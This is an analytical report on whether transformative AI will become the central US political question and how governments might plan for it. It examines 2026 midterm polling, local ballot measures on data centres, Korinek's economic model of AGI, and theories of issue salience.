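# Will transformative AI become the central political question, and how should governments plan for it?

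## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people normally do by thinking, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Such systems have spread through offices, schools and phones since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Politicians, economists and central bankers now argue about what will happen to jobs, taxes and money if the systems keep improving. One position combines a forecast that AI will dominate political debate within a few years with a recommendation that governments have a contingency plan in case AI changes the economy and the monetary system over a generation.

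People usually argue for the two together, but neither needs the other. A government can want a plan for something it does not expect. Wiltshire and Chang, in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, a piece for the Australian think tank the Grattan Institute, call mass unemployment and a collapsing tax base unlikely but not inconceivable, and they still want policy options ready. Their reasoning is that of anyone who insures a house. A plan is worth holding if

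probability of the event × share of the loss the plan would avoid × size of the loss > cost of the plan.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that would cost a tenth of a year's national income, and a plan would avoid a fifth of that loss. The left side is then 0.1% of national income, or a billion dollars in a trillion-dollar economy, which is far more than a planning office costs. The share of the loss avoided is the doubtful term. If nobody could carry out the plan, that share is zero, and so is the left side, however likely the shock is.

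The forecast could come true even if AI has barely altered the economy. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Disputes over land and electricity bills can dominate a campaign even when wages and profits have not changed. AI could also transform the economy without becoming the central political question, since an accountant who loses her job to software may tell a pollster that her main worry is "the economy". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group expected roughly this for 2026, with AI as "background music" that makes economic worries louder. AI's standing in the polls would therefore neither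 justify the plan nor count against it.

### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially any cognitive work a human can do. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, found researchers divided over whether AGI means matching humans at every task, generating economic value independently, or a looser kind of adaptability. Transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, so either could exist without the other. A system well short of AGI would be transformative if it took over most office work. AGI in a laboratory would not be transformative until firms adopted it, and firms took decades to absorb earlier general-purpose technologies.

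"Super intelligence" has two meanings. In the industry, the term, usually written as one word, refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In US federal documents, it can refer to any AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The order gave the new term the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so a federal document about SI may concern ordinary software. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This report uses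 "super intelligence" only in names and quotations.

Salience is how much weight an issue has in what people think about, vote on and argue over. It differs from opinion, because a voter may detest data centres and still choose a candidate for the candidate's position on petrol prices. To count as a central political question, an issue must pass a demanding test with three parts. More voters must name it as the most important problem than name any other, it must divide the parties, and it must fill the legislature's time.

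Displacement is the loss of work or hours because AI does tasks that employers used to pay people to do. A translator whose week shrinks from forty hours to twenty has suffered displacement, even though she isn't counted as unemployed. A contingency plan is a set of measures that a government designs, costs and authorises in advance and uses only if stated conditions occur. A trigger is a published threshold for an indicator that, when crossed, switches a measure on or off. Greenberg Gelbwaser and her co-authors come close to one when they suggest that countries with high household savings might let people withdraw perhaps a third of those savings early, but only once the government announces a significant and prolonged unemployment event. This falls short of a trigger because ministers could delay the announcement. A rule that opened the accounts after three months of unemployment above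 8% would be a trigger. An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that changes with the economy without a new law. Unemployment insurance is the standard example, since spending on it rises as people lose their jobs and falls as they find new ones.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour, rent and power, and $60,000 goes to wages and $40,000 to the owner, its labour share is 60%. If the owner then installs machines, halves the wage bill and sells the same bread for the same money, the labour share falls to 30%, but the bakery still contributes $100,000 to national income.

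The natural interest rate, which economists write r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. Nobody can observe it directly. Suppose that when loans are expensive, families in a town put off new kitchens and builders sit idle, and when loans are very cheap, every builder has a waiting list and raises his prices. At some rate in between, the builders have work and their prices hold steady, and r* is that rate for a whole economy. The zero lower bound is the point near zero below which a central bank can hardly cut its interest rate, because savers would rather hold banknotes than pay a bank to keep their money. If r* were minus 3% and inflation 2%, the central bank would need a rate of minus 1%, which it probably couldn't set.

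A monetary regime is the lasting set of rules that anchors a currency, such as a gold standard, a fixed exchange rate or an inflation target. Denmark keeps the krone close to a fixed rate against the euro, so a Danish family that books a Spanish flat in January can closely predict what it will cost in kroner in July.

### How people have put the claim

Pete Buttigieg, a former US transportation secretary and possible 2028 presidential candidate, made one of the best-known versions of the claim in his newsletter essay *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*. He thought it likely that managing the changes AI brings would soon be "the number one leadership challenge for world leaders". This is a claim about governing, and only indirectly about what voters care about. He also argued for preparation, calling for as much economic and political imagination as the Great Depression required, but he offered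 no plan.

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (a US foreign-policy institute), predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he grants that it did not matter in 2024. He expects people who lose work or feel unsafe to demand action, and he thinks that the longer governments wait, the more likely they are to pass a hasty law in the middle of a crisis. He connects the forecast to planning better than most writers do, because his argument gives governments a reason to draft policy before the pressure arrives.

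On the American right, Chaffetz (2026), in *2028 election will be a referendum on our AI-dominated future*, expected every other issue to become secondary. Chaffetz, a former Republican congressman, shares the forecast but would probably dislike much of what others put in a plan, because he fears that the disruption will give an opening to central planning. The economist Sebastien Laye was more guarded in the Washington Examiner's *AI should be a first-tier public policy issue*, writing that AI was not yet in the first tier but could be the main theme of 2028. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, predicted that AI's political salience would grow to match the money invested in it and its effect on society. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the most definite prediction in *Special Edition*, the day after the midterms: "We already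 know the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election: AI." His employer sells the technology and has an interest in how candidates talk about it, so his certainty should carry less weight.

Others have argued mainly for preparation. In Australia, The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025), an article on a security-policy institute's site, urged all countries to consider new economic models and social contracts. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They said that AI could drive a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in far less time, and asked for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, but Axios' *Top economists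 issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) observed that the organisers got this breadth by keeping the text vague. The list of names is therefore good evidence that the signatories are concerned, but not that they agree on any measure.

In Semafor's *A corruption election*, Ben Smith dismissed the backlash against AI as "a polling artifact", because most Americans object to a local data centre when a pollster asks, but hardly any name technology as the country's main problem without prompting. The economist John Cochrane, whom Axios quoted, objects to the call for action. He argues that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and he is glad that nobody "steered" the steam engine.

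Cochrane's objection applies most strongly to rules that take effect now. It applies less to a contingency plan, which leaves firms and inventors alone until stated conditions occur. But it still applies in part, because someone must choose those conditions and design the measures with the same poor knowledge of what is coming.

### AI in late 2026

In 2026, AI capability was rising fast and use was already wide. McGuire cites two studies that found the abilities of the leading models doubling about every four months since 2024, and he projects a 250-fold gain by the 2028 election, or roughly eight doublings. The research organisation METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. On a scale of that kind, a 250-fold gain means much longer tasks, not 250 times the economic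 value. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. Lehane wrote in November that half of Americans use an AI tool at least a few times a week, though he named no survey. By then the US government had opened America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer the public's questions, as MeriTalk reported. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was still describing superintelligence as on its way, according to Giella.

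### Land, labour and machines

None of this shows whether AI would change the economic system or only speed it up. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, has given the clearest account of how AI might change it. His paper *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) divides economic history into periods by which input to production people could not make more of.

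In the Malthusian age, before the industrial revolution, that ingredient was land. Korinek writes output as

Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is technology, T is land, L is labour and F describes how the ingredients combine. Technology barely moved and land was fixed. Labour was reproducible in the literal sense that people had children. Each extra worker on the same fields added less than the one before, and population grew until the last worker produced just enough to live on. Wages stayed at subsistence and land was the thing worth owning.

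In the industrial age, land gave up its place to capital, K, meaning machines and buildings:

Y = A F(K, L)

Technology now improved quickly, and people could multiply capital almost at will. The machines needed workers to run them, but the number of workers could not grow as fast. Labour became the bottleneck, so wages rose roughly in parallel with output, which grew about twentyfold in the advanced countries.

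With AGI, and with robots that follow soon after, Korinek's equation becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for AI computing power and robots. The plus sign carries the argument. An ordinary invention raises A and makes the existing workers more productive. M does the workers' job in their place, so perfectly that an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. Labour becomes reproducible again, this time in factories and data centres.

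Suppose work by people and machines together always earns 60% of national income. Without the new machines, people receive the whole 60%. With nine units of machine work for every unit of human work, people receive a tenth of that, so the labour share falls to 6%. The effect on wages is less certain. Korinek expects wages to fall as machines accumulate, and in his equation they do if other capital stays fixed. But if buildings and equipment grow as fast as the machines and technology improves, wages could hold steady or even rise while the labour share collapses, assuming that doubling every input doubles output.

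Korinek assumes that AGI arrives, and much depends on the word "perfectly", because labour stays scarce wherever only a human will do. He lists eight reasons why demand for people might persist, including laws that require judges to be natural persons and patients who want a therapist capable of feeling, but he thinks many of these reasons will fade. Other economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Korinek answers that the principle guarantees gains from trade but not a good price for what one sells. Horses kept a comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but still lost most of their economic value. His answer seems right, but it shows only that wages could fall, not that they will.

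If Korinek is right, the usual recession policy would not fit. Governments support incomes in a recession because they expect people to return to work and live on wages again. In Korinek's third age, output grows quickly, but wages are no longer the main way most people get a share of it. He points out that a small part of the growing output could compensate those who lose, but that redistributing it may be politically hard. Monetary policy would also face new conditions, with AI investment pushing the neutral interest rate (r*) up and worried workers pulling it down by saving more.

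### The electoral clock and the generational clock

Americans elect their House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. Australians choose a federal parliament at least every three years, Germans normally every four, and a British parliament can last five. A 25-year plan must therefore outlast about twelve House elections, or at least five British general elections, and most of the ministers who fund it will have left office before it is needed. Economic and monetary systems change more slowly. The classical gold standard held among the leading economies from the 1870s to 1914. The fixed exchange rates that 44 countries agreed on at Bretton Woods in 1944 lasted until the early 1970s. New Zealand pioneered the inflation target around 1990, and many central banks still use one.

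Experts disagree about which of these timescales AI will follow. Buttigieg expects the changes to take less time than the four years an American student spends in high school. Korinek said in the Stanford announcement that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Greenberg Gelbwaser and her co-authors think widespread effects on jobs will more likely come gradually and unevenly, because firms, regulators and workers adapt slowly.

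Governments face different planning problems depending on how fast the change is. If it is fast, it falls within a single term, and the government in office has to work with the laws and payment systems it inherited, so its response depends on how much its predecessors prepared. If it is slow, successive governments must maintain a plan that none of them has reason to use, and each will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere. At either speed, a new government cannot change the rules of the currency as freely as it changes a budget, because people with thirty-year mortgages, for example, rely on those rules for longer than any government will last.

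## How to measure whether AI is a central political question

Depending on the pollster, 1%, 21% or 56% of American voters treated AI as important around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. These figures are compatible because some pollsters asked voters to name one issue, some asked for several, and others asked about each issue separately. Campaign advertising, the legislature's timetable and local votes on data centres offer evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers, though it has its own faults.

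### The open question

For decades Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July, Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,200 adults by telephone. They answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. The July figures add up to 133% because some people named more than one problem.

Gallup has no category for AI. In the running table that accompanies Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named the nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", in August and September 2026, after three months below half a per cent. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The small rise since July could easily be chance, because in a sample of 1,200, anything from about six people to about eighteen rounds to 1%.

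The open-ended question measures what people already have in mind, without suggesting answers. A dominant issue shows up clearly in the responses. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem. Far fewer name AI now, which supports Ben Smith's point that hardly anyone names technology without prompting.

But the question probably understates AI's importance, because people tend to name the problem they feel rather than its cause. GZERO Media reported that US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in electricity demand. A pensioner who answers "my power bill" is counted under cost of living, even if a data centre is part of the reason. Jobs lost to software may be counted under unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so moving all of them to AI would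 bring AI to only about 2%. The cost-of-living answers could include more problems partly caused by AI, but the table doesn't show how many. Because the question is about problems, someone who thinks AI is the biggest thing happening in the country, and welcomes it, also has no reason to mention it.

Another open-ended question produced similar results. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9%. AI was not among the answers that at least 4% of voters gave.

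### The question in other countries

Pollsters elsewhere ask similar versions of this question but count the answers differently. Ipsos asks people in Britain for the most important issue facing the country, then for other important issues, and usually publishes the two combined. An issue can therefore score well even if few people name it first. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey, shows people a list and lets them choose up to two issues facing their country, so an issue missing from the list cannot score. If AI reached 5% in Britain on the Ipsos survey and 2% in Germany on Eurobarometer, that would not show that the British cared more about it.

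Comparing countries requires the same organisation to ask the same question in each. Gallup did so in 107 countries between March and October 2025, interviewing about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics ranked first in the US and only eight other countries. Taiwan was the only place where a significantly higher share of people than in the US named politics. Its economy depends on AI more directly than almost any other because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet AI was not its people's main concern. Across all the countries, the leading concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). The interviews ended a year before the midterms, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of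 late 2026. They suggest that AI ranks low in answers to the open question outside the US too.

### One choice from a list

When respondents choose from a list of issues, the pollster doesn't have to sort their answers, and everyone at least sees the word "AI". Echelon Insights asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen, shown in random order (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). AI was chosen by 1% of voters, and the cost of living by 29%. Another 3% named AI as their second choice.

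Other pollsters found much the same. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, cited by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. In a J.L. Partners survey, a third of voters picked the cost of living or the economy, and no other issue got more than 9% (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms*).

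Of all the polling questions, this one is closest to what voters do at an election, where they have one vote per contest and must set some concerns aside. That makes it the right one to use for the first part of the test of whether a political issue is central, but it has two weaknesses.

When voters choose from a list, an issue can rank first only if the pollster includes it. In February, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely voters a choice of the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change. A voter whose main concern was AI had to pick something else. Emerson did ask about AI regulation in September, and it was among the leading factors in voters' decisions, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. Splitting an issue into two options can also make each part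 look less important. Echelon listed "jobs and the economy" separately from the cost of living, and 10% of respondents chose "jobs and the economy".

A single-choice question also misses every concern below a voter's first. If AI were every voter's second concern, it would score zero. Cygnal found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove votes, but its other results show concerns that such a ranking can miss. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) of 1,500 likely voters led the firm to name data centres, along with distrust and economic frustration, among the forces shaping the midterm electorate. After the election, its respondents put AI companies and data centres beside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

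### Several choices

Poll questions that let people choose several issues also capture their second and third priorities. The share choosing AI on one such question from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, reportedly rose from 7% to 21% in a year.

The share of people who pick an issue is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues each person could choose. If a list has n issues and everyone picks k of them, the average issue scores k/n. With sixteen issues and one choice, the average is about 6%. With four choices it is 25%, so an issue at 21% would be slightly below average. In Echelon's poll, for example, the cost of living got 29% as a single choice and 46% when Echelon added second choices. In a poll by the Joseph Rainey Center, which Kauno diena also reported, 57% put the price of food, fuel or utilities among their top three issues. The pollsters and dates differ,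 but most of the increase probably comes from the extra choices.

The trend is more informative than the level, as long as the pollster keeps the question, the list of options and the kind of respondent the same. Navigator Research does not always do so. Its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) reports combined first and second choices among voters in contested districts. *A Winning Democratic Focus Attracted New and Old Voters Alike* (2026) draws on interviews with 3,000 people who had voted in the midterms, whereas Navigator's normal samples are 1,000 registered voters. Anyone comparing a post-election figure with one from the year before should check whether part of the change comes from a difference in who answered. If the wording and sample did stay the same, a tripling in a year is far too large to be chance.

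In the battleground survey, Navigator asked what Congress should make a top priority. People can sincerely answer that question about the government's agenda without letting their answer affect their vote.

### Rating each issue

Issues get their highest ratings when pollsters ask how much each one matters separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) used this format for sixteen issues. Among registered voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh, and 84% said the same of the economy. The sixteen percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important.

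Two Gallup surveys show the effect of the format especially clearly, because the same organisation ran them a month apart. In September, about 1% of respondents to the open question named technology. In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters to rate eleven issues. Half called the economy extremely important, and climate change came last with 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. AI and data centres came tenth, as the Cato Institute noted. If Gallup ranked the issues by the share of voters who called them extremely important, at least 29% said this of AI and data centres.

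The highest figure comes from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). In that poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. For the cost of living, the figures were 49% and 39%, for a total of 88%. Government corruption ranked higher still, with more than half of voters calling it crucial (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Similar results from CNN, NBC, Fox and AP don't count as separate evidence, because all four were reporting one survey by the firm SSRS (Hart, *Stayed Home, Switched, Walked Away*, 2026).

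Ratings show how widely people share a concern, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone would give up for it, because respondents can call as many issues "crucial" as they like. According to the Cato Institute, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Ohio had more than twenty local measures on data centres, yet its figure fell between the other two. If people had been reporting what decided their own vote, Ohio would probably have stood out at least a little. The near-uniform figures look more like a measure of general unease.

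### Why one electorate gives 1, 21 and 56 per cent

A hypothetical voter, a nurse in Columbus, Ohio, struggles with her grocery bill, thinks Washington is corrupt and dislikes the data centre that a developer plans near her house. When asked to rate issues, she calls the cost of living and corruption crucial and AI and data centres a major factor, which puts her in the 56%. If she can choose three or four priorities, she may include AI, which would put her in the 21%. If she can choose only one, she chooses the cost of living, so she is not in the 1%. Her answers are all honest, and an electorate made up mostly of people like her would produce all three figures.

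The cost of living, or the economy where a pollster asked about that instead, provides a common yardstick.

| Question | Pollster | AI | Cost of living or economy | AI relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, several answers counted | Gallup, September | 1% (all technology) | 13% | 8% |
| One choice from sixteen | Echelon Insights, June | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| First and second choices | Echelon Insights, June | 4% | 46% | 9% |
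| Rated "very important" | Pew Research Center, autumn | 44% | 84% | 52% |
| Rated "crucial" | AP Voter Poll, November | 23% | 49% | 47% |
| Rated "crucial" or "major" | AP Voter Poll, November | 56% | 88% | 64% |

When the question changes from choosing a single issue to the loosest rating, the score for the cost of living roughly triples, while AI's rises more than fiftyfold. Ratings can't exceed 100%, so the leading issues have less room to rise and the minor ones catch up. AI therefore looks like a serious rival only when people don't have to choose. The ratings are useful to a campaign manager who wants to know whether a careless remark about data centres will annoy people, but the relevant figure for whether AI has become the central question is the 1% who pick it when they can choose only one issue.

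### AI and data centres in one question

The AP question combined AI and data centres. A mother who worries about chatbots and a farmer who worries about a data centre's effect on his well could both answer "major factor". If people give that answer when either subject matters to them, the joint figure will be at least the larger of the two separate figures and at most their sum. For example, if 30% care about AI and 40% about data centres, the joint figure could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who cares about AI also cares about data centres, to 70%, if nobody cares about both.

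Pew asked about AI separately from data centres, and 44% rated it very important, 12 points below the AP figure. The data cannot show how much of that gap comes from AP's pairing of the two subjects, because "very important" and "major factor" are different thresholds, and Pew interviewed registered voters before the election while AP surveyed people who voted. The pairing also makes the result easy to misreport. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, which a reader will take to be about buildings.

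Much of the opposition to data centers is about the buildings themselves. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that local critics complain of noise, falling property values and the demand for power and water. A steelworks might draw similar complaints. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the webinar that Mills covered, argued that wider anxieties about AI also influence how people see data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" places where nobody works. A pollster could ask about AI and data centers separately and publish the overlap. Pairing them matters much less when people must choose among issues, since the New York Times and Siena paired them too and less than 1% of respondents chose them.

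### Votes on ballot measures

Unlike a poll, a ballot measure records a decision that has legal effect. On 3 November voters decided 41 local contests on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Giella's count differs, with 46 of 47 restrictive measures passing. The lower count is more useful because its breakdown separates restrictions that voters passed from construction proposals that they rejected.

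A record of 40 out of 41 is strong evidence of which side voters take when asked, but weaker evidence of salience, and weaker still about the country as a whole. The US has more than 3,000 counties and many thousands of cities and towns, and the 41 contests took place where a project was planned or feared and someone had got the question onto the ballot. The Cato Institute counted 21 of the successful restrictions in Ohio, which is more than three-quarters of them if it was counting the same 27. The measures ranged from outright bans and moratoriums to rules on zoning and approval, so a vote for one need not be a vote against data centres everywhere. Andrew Mamo, a webinar participant who advises Democratic candidates on communications, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, because some regions want the investment.

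Voters also give nothing up when they vote on a ballot measure, because they choose candidates separately on the same ballot. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres did back Democrats. CBS News (2026) reported that opponents of local construction voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, but Brown also led among younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. An exit poll alone cannot show whether data centres influenced those votes or whether people who already leaned towards Brown also disliked data centres.

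### Advertising and legislative time

The share of campaign advertisements that mention AI would show what candidates and their consultants, who have private polling, think will win votes. Researchers can count mentions or weight them by spending. Spending can mislead badly, because an interest group that cares about AI may pay for advertisements about immigration if those work better, and a few rich donors can pay for many advertisements on a subject that voters ignore. Searching for mentions can also miss advertisements about AI's effects, such as one about electricity bills that never uses the word "AI".

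Legislative time is hard to buy, and time spent on one subject is unavailable for others. The best measure would therefore be the share of floor debate, committee hearings and recorded votes that concern AI. People usually count bills instead, which is easier. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills over the last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute, but the fifty states consider tens of thousands of bills a year, so AI accounts for a few per cent at most. Bill counts can overstate attention to AI, since most bills die without a debate and a legislator can introduce one mainly for the press release. They can also understate it, since a long law that takes months to negotiate counts as one bill.

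Surveys of legislative staff provide a rough check. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring, and 93% put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI and data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Staff were guessing voters' priorities, not reporting their own schedules, but their guesses influence how their bosses spend their time.

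### The three-part test

AI clearly failed the first part of the test in November 2026, when only about 1% of voters chose it as the most important problem in single-choice questions from several pollsters, some of whom named data centres alongside it. Better wording might double or triple that share, but AI would still be far behind the cost of living.

The second part is whether the parties are divided over AI, and the evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests they are not. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. That 20-point gap is much smaller than the 51-point gap on environmental and climate policy, and it reflects how important voters consider AI, not which policies they favour. Pew did ask for positions on data centres. Among Democratic supporters, 75% disliked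 leaders who support building them nearby and 5% liked such leaders. Among Republican supporters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them, with the rest indifferent. Both groups therefore lean against nearby data centres, Democratic supporters more strongly, though party leaders could still turn the issue into a partisan fight.

The evidence so far suggests that AI doesn't dominate legislatures' time either. Only a few per cent of state bills concern AI, though that is a respectable share for a new subject. At the federal level, the Cato Institute expected friction between a Democratic Congress, some of whose members were already calling for hearings or restrictions, and a White House that prefers light regulation. If AI policy stalls there, a count of laws passed would miss the dispute, and hearings and floor time would be better measures.

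## How to judge whether AI will become the central question

An issue's poll score today is a poor guide to its score two years later. In April 2020, 45% of Gallup's respondents named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem, although hardly any of them could have heard of it before January. Terrorism climbed almost as steeply after September 2001. Such climbs are rare, and many causes with devoted campaigners stay near the bottom of the list for decades. Political scientists have several explanations for why some issues rise and others don't, and these lead to different predictions for AI.

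### Alarm and boredom

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most domestic "crises" reflect a cycle of rising public interest and growing boredom more than any real change in conditions. At first, experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes it very confident that the country can solve the problem. As people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, interest declines, and the issue ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn).

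The events of September 2026 look a lot like the alarm stage. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Within a day at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Senator Chris Murphy also showed the confidence expected at this stage, saying that the problem Coxon described "can easily be solved" through regulation.

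Downs expected an issue to go through the whole cycle if only a minority suffered from the problem, if the arrangements causing it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI met the first two conditions in 2026, when far more Americans used it than had lost work to it. Interest should therefore start to fall once voters learn what they would have to give up for the remedies, such as the property tax a town would have collected from a data centre it turned away.

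Downs's prediction that public concern will fade fails if most people begin to suffer from AI. It could also fail if each new model or accident restarts the alarm. Critics of Downs have added that interest can last when new institutions keep an issue alive. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, compared public concern with the organisational activity of the US government and found that activity peaked at the same time as concern or just after it. A government would probably find it easiest to create an AI planning office while people are alarmed.

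### One fight displaces another

Downs mostly followed issues one at a time, while the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider was more interested in how they compete. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, a presidential address to his profession, Schattschneider (1957) argued that intense conflicts push out less intense ones, so every great conflict overwhelms many smaller ones. The main threat to an issue is therefore that the public will start to care about something else, rather than the other side's arguments.

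Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, drew the electorate as a circle and cut it with different lines. Each line divides the same people into different camps, so moving the line turns some allies into opponents. If 100 voters split 52 to 48 between left and right, and 30 on each side want strict limits on AI, an election about AI would give those limits a majority of 60, half from each side. The leaders of the 52 have little reason to risk a majority they already hold. The leaders of the 48 have more to gain, but they would first have to abandon 18 of their own supporters.

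American politics in late 2026 resembles this example. Reuters' *L'audition de Jensen Huang donne un premier aperçu d'un enjeu pour 2028*, a newsletter from early December, described common ground between the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in advanced AI development, and Steve Bannon, one of the most influential voices in Trump's movement. An election about AI would put the two men on the same side. Under Schattschneider's theory, this cannot happen while the fight over Trump and the cost of living remains strong. But the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so one of the strongest conflicts may weaken just as the 2028 campaign begins.

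Schattschneider thought that an issue also needs visibility and links to other quarrels that divide people in the same way. Data centres provide both, because voters can see them and opposition to them fits easily with resentment of electricity companies and billionaires.

### Politicians first, voters later

*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, uses decades of congressional votes and opinion surveys to trace how race came to divide the American parties. In the early 1960s neither party was clearly identified with civil rights. About four-fifths of the Republicans in each chamber voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a larger share than among Democrats. But that same year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the act, to run against Lyndon Johnson, who had signed it. Over the following years, Republicans and Democrats in Congress moved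 apart on race. Voters noticed, and many eventually changed their party loyalties accordingly.

In an earlier article, Carmines and Stimson distinguished easy issues, which people can judge by gut feeling, from hard ones, which take some knowledge of policy. Whether to allow a data centre at the end of the road is an easy issue. Whether an outside auditor should inspect a model before its developer trains a successor is a hard one, and few voters would choose a president because of it.

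The theory implies that votes in Congress and the promises of presidential nominees give earlier warning than polls of voters. It also implies that AI could trouble nearly everyone without becoming a central question, if both parties settled on similar policies. Until recently, the public was barely divided by party over AI. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cited a Pew survey from June 2025 in which Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned about the growing use of AI. A year later, Democratic voters gave the subject more weight than Republican voters did, but the gap was still modest.

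### What robots and imports did to votes

Economists have measured how communities voted after machines and foreign competition took jobs from millions of people. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) studied industrial robots and the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each local labour market's exposure from its mix of industries and how many robots those industries had installed, so a town of car factories counted as highly exposed. To rule out other causes particular to American car towns, they also used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. The more exposed areas swung further towards Trump. The economists calculated that if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president.

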